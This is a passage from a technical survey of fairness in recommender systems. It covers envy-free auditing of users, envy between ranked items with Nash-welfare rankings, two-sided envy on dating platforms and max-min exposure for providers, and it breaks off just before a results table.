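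The two stopping rules deliberately overlap. A no-envy verdict allows a difference of up to $\epsilon$, while an envy verdict needs only a difference above zero, so either verdict is correct if Ann would gain 0.02 from Cleo's policy. Without this overlap, the audit could run indefinitely when the true difference is exactly $\epsilon$. The overlap ensures that the audit never has to detect a gap smaller than $\epsilon/2$. The number of trials is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.025 takes about 64 times as many trials as a gap of 0.2.

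A stricter limit on lost satisfaction doesn't always make the audit longer. In the MovieLens simulations, the audit was shortest at an intermediate $\alpha$. Every comparison involves Ann's own policy, so showing her more of her normal recommendations makes all the comparisons more precise, up to a point. When Ann does envy someone, the audit can even improve her experience, because some of the recommendations it tries come from a policy she prefers.

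### From one user to a whole platform

To certify the relaxed definition, Do and colleagues draw a random sample of $\tilde{M}$ users, compare each with $K$ randomly drawn policies, and run OCEF on all of them in parallel. Let $\delta$ be the permitted chance of error. The sample sizes are

$$\tilde{M} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{\lambda} \right\rceil, \qquad K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(3\tilde{M}/\delta)}{\ln(1/(1-\gamma))} \right\rceil$$

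where the brackets mean rounding up. Do and colleagues set $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ to 0.05, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 0.1. Then $\ln 60$ is 4.09, which divided by 0.1 and rounded up gives 41 users. For the policies, $\ln 2{,}460$ is 7.81, which divided by 0.105 and rounded up gives 75. The value of $\epsilon$ affects only how long the audit lasts.

Samples of this size are unlikely to miss widespread envy. If a tenth of users are envious, a sample of 41 misses them all with probability $0.9^{41}$, or about 1.3%. If a tenth of policies would suit Ann better than her own, 75 draws miss them all with probability of about 0.04%. The rest of the permitted error covers mistakes in the confidence intervals.

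As in an opinion poll, the formulas don't depend on the size of the population. The audit makes 3,075 comparisons, whereas checking every pair among 2,000 users would take almost four million. Tightening the tolerances $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 0.01 would require 410 users and 1,006 policies for each, or about 134 times as many comparisons as the audit makes now.

Auditing fewer users makes it easier to miss small minorities. If the system serves 1% of users badly, a sample of 41 has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. The platform can ignore these users under the relaxed definition, whereas under maximin the system's score would depend on the worst-served among them.

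The audit stops as soon as it finds one envious user and reports that the system is not envy-free. A failed audit therefore shows that at least one user prefers another user's policy, but the system may still satisfy the relaxed definition.

### Zero envy and bad recommendations

Do and colleagues tested the audit on simulated users. They took listening histories from about 1,900 Last.fm users and ratings from 2,000 MovieLens users, kept 2,500 items in each dataset, and filled in missing entries by matrix completion, which infers them from patterns across users. They treated the completed tables as the users' true preferences. A second model then predicted these preferences from a sample of the entries.

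The researchers varied the number of latent factors in this second model, the hidden traits that describe users and items. With one factor, the model amounted to a popularity chart that gave everyone the same recommendations, so there was no envy. Envy appeared with an intermediate number of factors, then fell once the model had enough of them to capture people's tastes. A platform that replaced a popularity chart with mediocre personalization might therefore serve most of its users better even though its envy score got worse.

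The two systems that Do and colleagues used to test the audit illustrate the same problem. Both chose items at random, with probabilities that rose with predicted relevance $s_a$:

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{\beta s_a}$$

The system was envy-free with $\beta$ at 5 but not at a higher value, which the main text gives as 10 and the appendix as 15. Do and colleagues explain that the lower setting is closer to random, which makes users' recommendations more alike. Suppose one of 2,500 items has a predicted relevance of 0.9 for Ann and the rest have 0.4. The system recommends that item about 0.5% of the time when $\beta$ is 5 and 6% of the time when it is 10. The system that qualified for a certificate of envy-freeness therefore made less use of its predictions about each user.

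An envy audit can only compare one user's recommendation policy with policies the platform already gives other users. Do and colleagues show that an envy-free system is close to optimal if the existing policies cover nearly every policy that could be optimal for some user. This condition is demanding, because 2,500 items and only three contexts produce more than 15 billion potentially optimal policies. Do and colleagues present envy-freeness as a complement to other fairness checks.

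Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Envy-Free but Still Unfair* that envy is the wrong measure for personalized recommendations. In their example, 99 users like only blue items and one likes only red items. If everyone receives the same five blue items, nobody is envious, but the user who likes red items gets nothing of value. This is a serious objection to using envy-freeness alone, and a minimum-utility score would reveal the problem.

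Their opposite example is less convincing. Each blue user receives two blue and three red items, and the red user receives two red and three blue. Everyone has a utility of 2 but would get 3 from the list of a user of the other color. Aird and colleagues call this outcome perfectly fair even though everyone envies someone. But if the items are not scarce, every user could have five items they like, and the envy is a correct sign that the system is sending items to the wrong people. The relaxed definition with tolerances of 0.1 would miss this because each blue user envies only one person in 100, and the red user, who envies everyone else, is only 1% of the population.

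### Running the audit on real people

A real audit would deliberately give people recommendations that may be worse than their usual ones. Do and colleagues say that the auditor must follow the ethical standards for randomized experiments and ensure that using other people's policies does not violate privacy, and they then assume that both issues are resolved. The limit on lost satisfaction protects people only partly, because it applies to an average. Ann loses a few minutes to a bad song, but a job seeker who misses a suitable vacancy during the audit may lose much more. Ben's recommendations may also reveal something about his health or finances to anyone who can guess whose they are.

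The method also assumes that tastes and policies stay fixed during the audit. According to Do and colleagues, this is reasonable if significant changes take weeks, but an audit can last longer. In a version that pooled users by gender and occupation, the audit took roughly 1,000 to 10,000 recommendations per user. Someone who hears 30 recommended songs a day would need one to eleven months to receive that many. Larger groups shorten the audit, and in one simulation with groups of 150 people, 150 recommendations each were enough. Do told AIhub that the model still needed to account for changes in users' behavior during the audit.

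No platform appears to have published such an audit, although three of the four researchers worked at Meta AI. When Do and colleagues restated the method in 2023, they still relied on simulations and said they hoped the relaxed definition would encourage deployment.

Later researchers have used the envy measures without the experiment. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) scored seven recommenders on four datasets, using interactions withheld from training to judge relevance. Between 39% and 91% of users would have gained more than 0.05 in precision (the share of their ten recommended items that were relevant) from another user's list. These figures are less alarming than they sound. Precision on ten items changes in steps of 0.1, so one extra relevant item on any of more than 1,500 other lists was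 enough to make a user envious.

They also report that the average of each user's largest envy never exceeded 0.0052, and conclude that this measure barely distinguishes between recommenders. But if at least 39% of users have envy above 0.05, the average must be at least 0.019, so the reported figure cannot be right. The results for this measure and for mean envy over all pairs seem to have been swapped. If so, the insensitive measure is mean envy over all pairs, which Patro and colleagues used to evaluate FairRec.

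In another test, Rampisela and colleagues gave all users relevant items, then switched 10% of users at a time to irrelevant ones. The share of envious users kept rising as accuracy fell, even as the recommendations became equally bad for everyone. They consider this a flaw because they want a fairness measure to reflect differences between users. This result is expected for envy, though, since an item that is irrelevant to the person who receives it may be relevant to someone else.

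Assuming a fixed policy also leaves out envy that arises while a system is still learning. In *Envious Explore and Exploit*, Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025) study users with identical tastes who arrive one after another, for instance to ask a navigation app for a route. Early users try uncertain options, and later ones benefit from what the system has learned. In the simplest example, there are two options, each with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first user gets 0.5 on average. The second gets the same option if it was worth at least 0.5 and the untried one otherwise, for an average of 0.625. If the order of arrival is random each round, these advantages partly cancel out, and the largest gap between users grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. If the same people always come first, the gap grows in proportion to that number.

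When items are scarce, envy may be unavoidable and need not be unfair. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) describes a career fair with few interview places, where a student envies another with much higher grades who gets an interview. On dating and recruitment sites, users can also envy others who are recommended more favorably to the other side. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) shows that a policy without such envy on either side always exists, but it may produce fewer matches.

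## Envy between ranked items

FairRec assigns the same value to every showing of an item, whoever sees it. *Fair Division with Two-Sided Preferences* (2022) points out that this makes producers indifferent between customers, although a jazz record gains little from being shown to people who dislike jazz. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, drop that assumption and apply the envy test to items instead of users. They treat positions in users' lists as the scarce goods, and one item envies another if it would gain by taking over the other's positions.

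In place of an item's preferences, Saito and Joachims use its impact. Let $e(k)$ be the chance that a user looks at position $k$, let $r(u,i)$ be the relevance of item $i$ to user $u$, and let $X_{u,j,k}$ be the probability that item $j$ has position $k$ in that user's list. In item $j$'s positions, item $i$ would have an impact of

$$\text{Imp}_i(X_j) = \sum_u \sum_k e(k)\, r(u,i)\, X_{u,j,k}$$

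Setting $j = i$ gives the item's actual impact. If a song's relevance to Ann is 0.6 and she looks at the second position half the time, putting the song there adds 0.3 to its impact. The impacts of all items add up to the users' total utility.

Because the rankings can be random, a song can get a slot with 30% probability. This makes positions divisible, so Saito and Joachims can require exact envy-freeness instead of envy-freeness up to one good (EF1).

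### The objection to proportional exposure

Researchers on fair ranking had usually given items exposure in proportion to their merit, meaning their relevance summed over all users. The general form of this rule has a "link function" $f$:

$$\frac{\text{Exp}_i}{f(\text{Merit}_i)} = \frac{\text{Exp}_j}{f(\text{Merit}_j)} \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

Saito and Joachims object that nobody has justified the usual choice, $f(x) = x$, and that the square of merit would be just as easy to defend. They also object that exposure does not account for who sees each item. A hiring site could give men and women equal exposure while showing the men for well-paid jobs and the women for badly paid ones.

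The linear rule also disadvantages low-valued items more in impact than in exposure. If every user values one song at 0.9 and another at 0.1, the first gets nine times the exposure and 81 times the impact.

Saito and Joachims propose two axioms in place of a link function. Envy-freeness requires $\text{Imp}_i(X_i) \ge \text{Imp}_i(X_j)$ for every pair of items. Dominance over uniform ranking requires every item to have at least as much impact as it would if the system shuffled the catalogue at random for each user, and at least one item to have more. Shuffling takes no optimization, so they regard a platform as actively harming any item it leaves worse off than shuffling would.

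The second axiom adds little to the first. Under random order, an item's impact is the average of $\text{Imp}_i(X_j)$ over all items $j$, so an item that would not gain from any other item's positions is already at or above that average. *Fair Division* (2020) gives the general result: with additive utilities, envy-freeness implies that everyone gets a proportional share, but the reverse does not hold. The second axiom's only new requirement is that some item gains over random order, which is impossible in some markets. If each item is equally relevant to all users, an item can gain over random order only if another loses.

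### Two listeners and two songs

In Saito and Joachims's example, the first song has a relevance of 0.8 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben, and the second has 0.3 and 0.4. Each listener looks only at the top slot. The songs' merits are 1.3 and 0.7, so proportional exposure gives them 1.3 and 0.7 of the two top slots. The allocation that is best for users gives the first song all of Ann's slot and 30% of Ben's.

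| Rule | Song 1's share of Ann's slot | Song 1's share of Ben's slot | Impact of song 1 | Impact of song 2 | Largest envy | Users' total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 100% | 100% | 1.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 100% | 30% | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Highest product of impacts | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.20 |
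| Impact proportional to merit | 96% | 0% | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Highest minimum impact | 64% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 1.02 |

Proportional exposure violates both axioms. The second song's impact is 0.28, below the 0.35 it would have under random order. It would have an impact of $0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.42$ in the first song's positions, so its envy is 0.14. Maximizing the product of the impacts, which economists call Nash welfare, satisfies both axioms but makes the rankings slightly less useful to listeners.

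Saito and Joachims do not compute the last two rows. They dismiss a rule that makes each item's impact proportional to its merit because, they argue, it merely leads to random order. That is true with a single user, but here the rule leaves both songs better off than random order and creates no envy. The last row applies maximin to the songs, which helps the worst-off song as much as possible. This takes about a third of Ann's slot away from the song she prefers. That song then has less impact than under random order and would gain 0.28 by swapping positions with the other, so maximin creates envy here.

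Proportional exposure can do much worse in large markets. Saito and Joachims construct a market with $n$ users and $n$ items, in which some items are more relevant than others to every user and some users are more interested than others in every item. With 100 of each, the least relevant item gets less than 4% of the impact it would get if items were ranked at random. It would get at least 50 times its current impact if it had the most relevant item's positions.

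### Nash welfare and its guarantees

The Nash welfare policy solves

$$\max_X \prod_i \text{Imp}_i(X_i) \quad \text{or, equivalently,} \quad \max_X \sum_i \log \text{Imp}_i(X_i)$$

Maximizing Nash welfare, the product of the items' impacts, gives every item some impact if possible, because the product is zero if any item has none. A 10% gain in any item's impact raises the product by 10%. Multiplying all of one item's relevance scores by ten therefore doesn't change which policy is best, and Nash welfare, unlike maximin, doesn't require comparing the size of one item's impact with another's.

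There is also a theoretical reason to single out this rule. Among rules that allocate indivisible goods by maximizing some function of people's utilities, maximum Nash welfare was already known to be the only one that guarantees EF1. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that it is still the only one when the guarantee allows the removal of any fixed number of goods instead of one.

Kroer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Scalable Fair Division for 'At Most One' Preferences*, explain the connection with envy through an imaginary market. Suppose each item has its own provider, all providers have the same budget of play money, and prices adjust until every position sells. No provider can envy another, because each could have bought the other's positions. When only the top slot counts, the Nash welfare policy gives exactly this outcome. In the example above, each slot costs a provider's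 full budget, and each provider buys the slot where its song has more impact.

With one slot per list, Saito and Joachims's guarantees therefore hold exactly. Their policy is envy-free, gives every item at least the impact it would have under a random ordering, and is Pareto optimal, meaning that no item can gain unless another loses.

With longer lists, only Pareto optimality remains exact. An item can appear only once in each list, so its provider may have money left and nothing useful to buy. Kroer and Peysakhovich give an example with two people who can each use at most one unit of any good. Both people value the first good at 1, and two units of it are available. Only one unit of the second good is available, which the first person values at 1 and the second at 100. Maximizing Nash welfare gives each person a unit of the first good and gives the second person 99.5% of the second good.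 The first person then values their own bundle at 1.005 and the second person's at 1.995.

Saito and Joachims limit this envy by assuming that items have close substitutes. Two items are "$\epsilon$-twins" if their relevance differs by at most $\epsilon$ for every user. Suppose $K$ positions count, every item has at least $K+1$ twins, and the ratio of items to users stays bounded. Then each item's envy and its shortfall from its random-order impact are both at most a constant times $\epsilon$. In outline, at most $K$ items can fill their allowance in any one list, so at least one twin always has room for more, and the market argument applies again.

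This is a strong assumption. If 20 positions count, every item needs 21 near-copies that match it for every user, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant. Kroer and Peysakhovich prove that the condition is likely to hold in large markets where a few hidden traits determine tastes, an assumption also built into many recommender systems. The condition is least plausible for an unusual item with a small audience.

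### The adjustable version

Nash welfare can cost users a lot, so Saito and Joachims add a parameter $\alpha \ge 0$:

$$\max_X \sum_i \text{Merit}_i^{\alpha} \log \text{Imp}_i(X_i)$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary Nash welfare, and higher values favor popular items and raise users' utility. In the two-song example, the impacts are 0.85 and 0.36 when $\alpha$ is 1, and there is still no envy. When $\alpha$ is 2, they are 1.00 and 0.24, which leaves the second song worse off than under proportional exposure.

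The guarantees weaken accordingly. With one slot, the policy ensures only that

$$\frac{\text{Imp}_i(X_i)}{\text{Merit}_i^{\alpha}} \ge \frac{\text{Imp}_i(X_j)}{\text{Merit}_j^{\alpha}}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, an item with half the average merit can count on only half of its random-order impact.

Saito and Joachims present their approach as a way to avoid choosing a link function, but setting $\alpha$ reintroduces that choice. If each item is equally relevant to all users and only the top slot counts, the rule gives exposure in proportion to $\text{Merit}^{\alpha}$. Ordinary Nash welfare ($\alpha = 0$) then gives every item equal exposure, so a song that everyone values at 0.9 appears no more often than one that everyone values at 0.1. Few listeners would want this. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) makes a related criticism of Nash welfare as a default fairness benchmark,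 because it ranks efficiency above an equal say in decisions and researchers often leave this normative choice implicit.

### Mean max envy and the experiments

To score a policy, Saito and Joachims take each item's largest envy and average over the $n$ items:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \max_j \big(\text{Imp}_i(X_j) - \text{Imp}_i(X_i)\big)$$

This is mean max envy. Under proportional exposure in the example, it is the average of 0 and 0.14, or 0.07. Like mean envy among users, it depends on the scale of each party's scores. Two further measures avoid this by using ratios: the share of items whose impact is at least 10% above its random-order level, and the share at least 10% below. (Rampisela (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, warns that scores combining fairness with relevance often disagree with one another.)

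In their main experiments, Saito and Joachims simulated 100 users and 50 items. Only the top five positions counted, and attention to position $k$ was proportional to $1/k$. They varied how much relevance depended on general popularity rather than random individual tastes. At the strongest popularity setting, 80% of items had over 10% less impact than under random ordering when items were ranked by relevance, and 40% did under proportional exposure. Maximizing Nash welfare caused no such losses, and its mean max envy stayed close to zero at every setting.

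Users' utility fell under Nash welfare as popularity grew more important, because the policy had to take more and more exposure away from widely liked items. Under the other two policies, utility rose. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 was a better compromise in these simulations. It reduced envy by more than 40% compared with proportional exposure, and users' utility was only about 4% lower even at the strongest popularity setting.

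Saito and Joachims also added an independent random error to every relevance score before computing the rankings, then measured the results with the true scores. Fairness hardly changed, but this is a mild test because an item's impact is a sum over 100 users, so independent errors mostly cancel out. A model that underrated a song by the same percentage for everyone would also leave Nash welfare unaffected. A model that confused the tastes of two groups of listeners would be a harder test, since it would send songs to the wrong audience.

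Experiments on two further datasets, Delicious and Wiki10-31K, had realistic prediction errors but did not use a real marketplace. Documents stood in for users, and 100 labels stood in for items. Nash welfare again produced almost no envy. On Delicious, setting $\alpha$ to 1 gave users slightly more utility than proportional exposure but also produced more envy, so this setting's advantage in the simulations doesn't hold everywhere.

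The policy was slow to compute at first. In *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm* (2024), Uehara, Ikeda and colleagues obtained comparable rankings about 1,000 times faster by running a different algorithm on a graphics processor.

### When the items are people

On dating and hiring platforms, the recommended "items" are people, who may well mind how the platform ranks them. In *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (January 2026), Tomita and Yokoyama extend item envy to both sides of such a market. A match requires two people to choose each other, and a person's utility is their expected number of matches. Ann envies Cleo, who is on the same side, if Ann would expect more matches with Cleo's positions in other people's lists and her own list unchanged. A policy is doubly envy-free if nobody envies anyone on their own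 side.

Shuffling every list at random always eliminates envy between ranked items, because everyone on the same side then has the same chance of each position. Suppose two candidates want the same job, and the employer would accept the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.8, but looks at the second position only half the time. Ranking by the employer's preference gives $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$ expected matches, but the second candidate envies the first. Random order removes the envy and gives 1.35 expected matches. The loss is small here because the employer likes both candidates.

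To do better than random order, Tomita and Yokoyama use a Nash welfare product for each side and improve the two in turn. The combined problem is no longer convex, so the procedure might converge to a poor solution or not converge at all, although it converged in their main simulations. They prove that the result is doubly envy-free if only one slot counts and each side's product is the highest possible given the other side's recommendations. With longer lists, the guarantee is again approximate and requires near-twins on both sides.

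The table compares this method with one that tries to maximize matches. Envious pairs are totals for both sides.

| Market | Matches, match-maximizing | Matches, Nash | Envious pairs, match-maximizing | Envious pairs, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 75 by 50 people, no shared popularity | 136.4 | 136.0 | 21 | 0.1 |
| Simulated, 75 by 50 people, strong popularity | 90.5 | 79.6 | 2,465 | 2 |
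| Japanese dating platform, 200 by 200 people | 111.4 | 90.4 | 765 | 45 |

Removing envy barely reduced the number of matches when people's tastes differed, but it reduced matches by 12% when tastes largely agreed and by 19% on the dating data. The 19% loss is large given that the 765 envious pairs were only about 1% of all possible pairs. A simpler method, which repeatedly computed the best one-to-one pairing, gave 96.8 matches and 246 envious pairs. But the number of envious pairs doesn't measure how strong the envy is, and the Nash method also distributed matches more evenly. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of matches and close to 1 when one person has them all, fell from 0.52 to 0.38 on one side and from 0.60 to 0.48 on the other.

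Tomita and Yokoyama also added errors to the preference estimates. As the errors grew, many methods produced fewer envious pairs but also fewer matches. As with the near-random systems that Do and colleagues audited, a platform can have less envy because its estimates of users' preferences are less accurate.

### Whose interest item envy measures

In the example with one employer, the second candidate envies the first for a position that the employer would rather give to the first. Matching theorists usually count envy only when it is "justified", meaning that the other side also prefers the person who envies to the person envied. *Fair Division with Two-Sided Preferences* notes that this idea underlies the standard notion of stable matching. By that test, ranking the candidates by the employer's preference is fair, so double envy-freeness gives weaker candidates a stronger claim than matching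 theory does.

The Nash method also arranges Ann's list for the benefit of the people who appear in it. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, proposes instead that each person's list be the best one for them, given everyone else's lists. Tomita argues that people see their own recommendations but not their positions in other people's lists, so they will notice and resent a poor list. Tomita did not test this method against the Nash method.

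When the ranked items are songs or products, the interests at stake belong to users and providers. An item's "preference" for a position is an estimate of how much a user would like the item, so envy between two songs means that one would reach more receptive listeners in the other's place. Whether this wrongs anyone depends on what the providers want. Saito and Joachims let impact mean clicks, bookings or revenue, but *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) reports that little data exists on what providers consider fair. Some evidence about people in general comes from a survey experiment in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), where participants rated envy-free and proportional allocations as the fairest. This supports both of Saito and Joachims's axioms, at least for dividing goods among people.

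Treating each item as a separate claimant also favors providers with many items. If one seller lists a product nine times and another lists the same product once, ordinary Nash welfare gives the first seller 90% of the exposure when only one slot counts. *TFROM* (2021), which proposes another two-sided method, includes a definition of fairness that allows this kind of result, since it gives providers exposure in proportion to the number of items they offer. To avoid this, a platform can add up each provider's impact across all their items before taking the product.

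## Raising the exposure of the worst-off provider

*P-MMF* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds up exposure by provider and tries to raise the lowest total. By this measure, a seller with one popular product and nine neglected ones may be doing well. FairRec sets a minimum level of exposure and then recommends by relevance, whereas P-MMF keeps weighing relevance to users against the exposure of the provider furthest behind. P-MMF also handles users who arrive one at a time.

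### A sum plus a minimum

Over a window of $T$ arrivals with $K$ items per list, P-MMF looks for the lists that maximize

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i \in L_t} s_{t,i} \;+\; \lambda \min_p \frac{e_p}{\gamma_p}$$

Here $L_t$ is the list for the $t$-th user, $s_{t,i}$ is the predicted relevance of item $i$ to that user, $e_p$ is the number of times provider $p$'s items appear, and $\gamma_p$ is the provider's weight. A larger $\lambda$ gives up more relevance to raise the minimum. Because the objective includes only average relevance, the loss can fall on a few users.

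The weights decide what counts as equal treatment. A shop with weight 20 counts as worse off than a shop with weight 10 until it has twice the exposure. In the main experiments the weight grows with the size of the catalogue:

$$\gamma_p = KT\left(1+\frac{1}{|P|}\right)\frac{|I_p|}{|I|}$$

where $|P|$ is the number of providers and $|I_p|/|I|$ is the provider's share of all items. A publisher with 50 games therefore needs ten times the exposure of a publisher with five before the formula treats them as equals. Xu and colleagues appeal to "equity", which they define as distributing resources according to need, but a large catalogue is an odd measure of need.

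Each $\gamma_p$ is also a cap on the provider's exposure. The caps add up to only $KT/|P|$, one average provider's share, more than the number of slots. With 23 providers, filling the slots uses about 96% of the total allowance. Exposure must therefore stay close to proportional to catalogue size even when $\lambda$ is zero, and the minimum mostly determines which small providers bear the remaining shortfall.

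### A price for each provider

Total relevance is a sum over users, so a system can maximize it one user at a time, but the exposure of the worst-off provider depends on the recommendations made to all users in the window. Whether to show a user a neglected shop, for example, depends on whether someone who likes that shop better will arrive later. Even if every arrival is known in advance, the system must make one yes-or-no decision per item per user, which is about three million decisions for 256 arrivals on the Yelp data.

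The way around this is to write the minimum as the smallest possible weighted average:

$$\lambda \min_p \frac{e_p}{\gamma_p} = \min_{w} \sum_p \frac{\lambda w_p}{\gamma_p}\, e_p, \qquad w_p \ge 0, \quad \sum_p w_p = 1$$

For any fixed $w$, the right-hand side is a sum over showings, and each showing of provider $p$ adds a bonus of $\lambda w_p/\gamma_p$. The system can therefore add the bonuses to the relevance scores and show the $K$ items with the highest totals. It only has to learn one number per provider, known as a dual variable or shadow price, and the bonus acts as a negative price.

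P-MMF starts with all prices at zero and adjusts them after each user arrives. The simplified run below has two providers, A and B, with equal weights, and one slot per user. Showing a provider raises its price by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2.

| Arrival | Relevance of A and B | Prices of A and B | Relevance minus price | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9, 0.6 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.6 | A |
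| Ben | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.6, 0.8 | B |
| Cleo | 0.9, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.5 | A |

B is shown once, to Ben, who loses 0.2. Ann or Cleo would have lost more. If Ben had valued B at only 0.3, he would have seen A, B's discount would have grown to 0.4, and Cleo would have seen B instead. The actual algorithm smooths the updates, compares showings with each provider's remaining allowance, and uses $\lambda$ to limit the combined discounts.

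The method is fast, taking 17–18 milliseconds per user on a graphics processor, and the time hardly grows with the number of items. Xu and colleagues prove that the gap from the best plan made with full knowledge of the window is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. But this bound rules out no result over long windows, because the objective is an average per arrival and cannot exceed about $K+\lambda$.

### The minimum against a logarithm

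The paper compares its minimum with a "proportional fairness" term, $\sum_p \log(1+e_p/\gamma_p)$. Suppose three shops, each with a weight $\gamma_p$ of 10, share twelve slots. Exposures of 2, 2 and 8 are better than 1, 5 and 6 under maximin, but worse under the logarithmic term, because $1.2 \times 1.2 \times 1.8 = 2.59$ is less than $1.1 \times 1.5 \times 1.6 = 2.64$. Under the logarithmic term, a large gain for the second shop can make up for a loss to the worst-off one.

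Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the term would be Nash welfare, which gives the same ranking as maximin in this example ($2 \times 2 \times 8 = 32$ against $1 \times 5 \times 6 = 30$). With the 1, a provider's first showing is worth at most twice as much as the last one before its cap, and a provider with no exposure contributes zero instead of negative infinity.

On a 5% sample of the Yelp data with ten providers, Xu and colleagues solved the problem exactly with each term. At $\lambda$ of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the minimum raised the exposure of the least-exposed 60% of providers by about 19%, 19% and 13%, and the logarithm raised it by 10%, 16% and 10%. They conclude that max-min gives fairer recommendations. However, the two terms are on different scales, so the same $\lambda$ doesn't give fairness the same weight in both. A fair test would compare them at an equal loss of utility to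 users.

### Four datasets, and who was missing from them

The full experiments used Yelp reviews, Steam games and two categories of Amazon products. They treated brands as the providers on Amazon, publishers on Steam and cities on Yelp. P-MMF had the highest combined score (summed relevance plus the minimum, with $\lambda = 1$) in all twelve comparisons. Its lead over the next best method was 10.9% on Steam with five-item lists and between 0.6% and 2.0% in the other eleven.

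The combined score is a poor measure of how the worst-off provider fares. With ten-item lists, relevance can contribute up to ten points, and the worst-off provider's exposure no more than about one. On Amazon Beauty, P-MMF scored 9.43 against 9.31, and the difference could come from either relevance or the worst-off provider's exposure.

*LTP-MMF* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports the two parts separately and addresses a problem that P-MMF does not. A recommender learns only from the items it shows, and its next update often treats unshown items as disliked. The predicted relevance of a neglected provider's items then falls, so recommending them appears to sacrifice more relevance in every round. LTP-MMF adds an exploration bonus for items with little data. The table gives results for ten-item lists, with the minimum expressed as a fraction of $\gamma_p$.

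| | Click rate: FairRec | P-MMF | LTP-MMF | Lowest exposure: FairRec | P-MMF | LTP-MMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.687 | 0.611 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.314 | 0.363 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.575 | 0.526 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.535 | 0.545 |
| Amazon Baby | 0.531 | 0.512 | 0.515 | 0 | 0.560 | 0.571 |

P-MMF helped the worst-off provider, but the click rate was 4–11% lower than under FairRec. Exploration improved both the worst-off provider's exposure and the click rate, clearly on Yelp but barely on the other datasets. With twenty-item lists, P-MMF had the higher minimum exposure on Yelp and Beauty, perhaps because longer lists leave fewer items unseen, which weakens the feedback loop.

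FairRec's zeros seem to come from the same rounding effect as on Last.fm. If each window held 256 arrivals, as in the P-MMF tests, ten-item lists would provide 2,560 slots for 2,756 Beauty items, so the floor would round down to zero. With twenty-item lists, the floor would be one on Beauty and Baby but still zero on Yelp, and FairRec's minimum does rise above zero only on Beauty and Baby.

All these results leave out the smallest providers, a serious omission for a method meant to serve the worst-off. Both papers dropped any provider with fewer than five items before testing. According to LTP-MMF, this removed 51% of providers on Beauty, 61% on Baby and 25% on Steam.

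### Maximin during training

P-MMF and LTP-MMF adjust the output of a trained model. In *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead apply maximin during training, which creates a different problem. Large models train on small batches of data, and the minimum over all the data is not the sum of the minimums over batches. If one batch of users gets four sports stories and no business stories, and the next gets the reverse, the minimum is zero in each batch but four overall. The researchers prove that the resulting error grows as batches get smaller and the number of groups increases. Their algorithm, FairDual, carries shadow prices from batch to batch and uses them to give more weight to training examples from neglected groups.

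One test of FairDual used BigRec, a recommender built on a language model that reads a user's history as text. On a news-reading dataset, with five recommendations per user, FairDual raised the fairness score from 1.63% to 2.82% compared with ordinary training, and accuracy, measured by NDCG, from 1.02% to 1.15%. The researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to the method's correction of a bias towards popular items. The fairness score is an aggregate over the worst-off 20% of groups, and a group can be a topic such as sports, so the score is only loosely linked to disadvantaged providers.

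More recent work focuses even less on the worst-off provider. In *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) leave the recommender unchanged and train a small add-on that corrects its scores. On Amazon Beauty, this lowered the Gini index of provider exposure from 0.73 to 0.63, but also lowered NDCG from 0.100 to 0.094. They measure evenness and do not report the lowest exposure. Their default target gives a third of all exposure each to the top 20% of providers, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%, ranked by past exposure. Meeting this target would make the middle group the worst off, since its providers would average a third of the exposure of those in the bottom group.

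Much of the concern about fairness in language-model recommenders is about users. *FAIDER* (2026) addresses how demographic details in a user's profile can change recommendations even when the user's history stays the same, and identifies provider exposure as a separate objective.

### New items and the worst n percent

A newly added item has no history, so a system must guess its audience from its description. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness among New Items in Cold Start Recommender Systems*, apply maximin to such items but replace exposure with success at reaching the right people. Let $U_i$ be the users who chose item $i$ in the test data, and $z_{u,i}$ the item's rank among all new items for user $u$. The item's score is

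$$\text{MDG}_i = \frac{1}{|U_i|}\sum_{u \in U_i} \frac{\mathbf{1}[z_{u,i} \le 100]}{\log_2(1+z_{u,i})}$$

which is 1 if the item comes first for everyone who wants it and 0 if it never reaches any of their top 100.

Their definition of fairness uses the score of the worst-off item, but their metric averages the scores of the worst-off 10% or 20% of items to be more robust to noise. If only one test user chose an item, for example, moving it from rank 100 to rank 101 for that user drops its score from 0.15 to 0. In a large catalogue, the lowest score is also likely to be zero for every system, which makes it useless for comparing them.

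Averaging makes the result depend on $n$. These are the scores for four recommenders and a random ordering on 905 new films from MovieLens:

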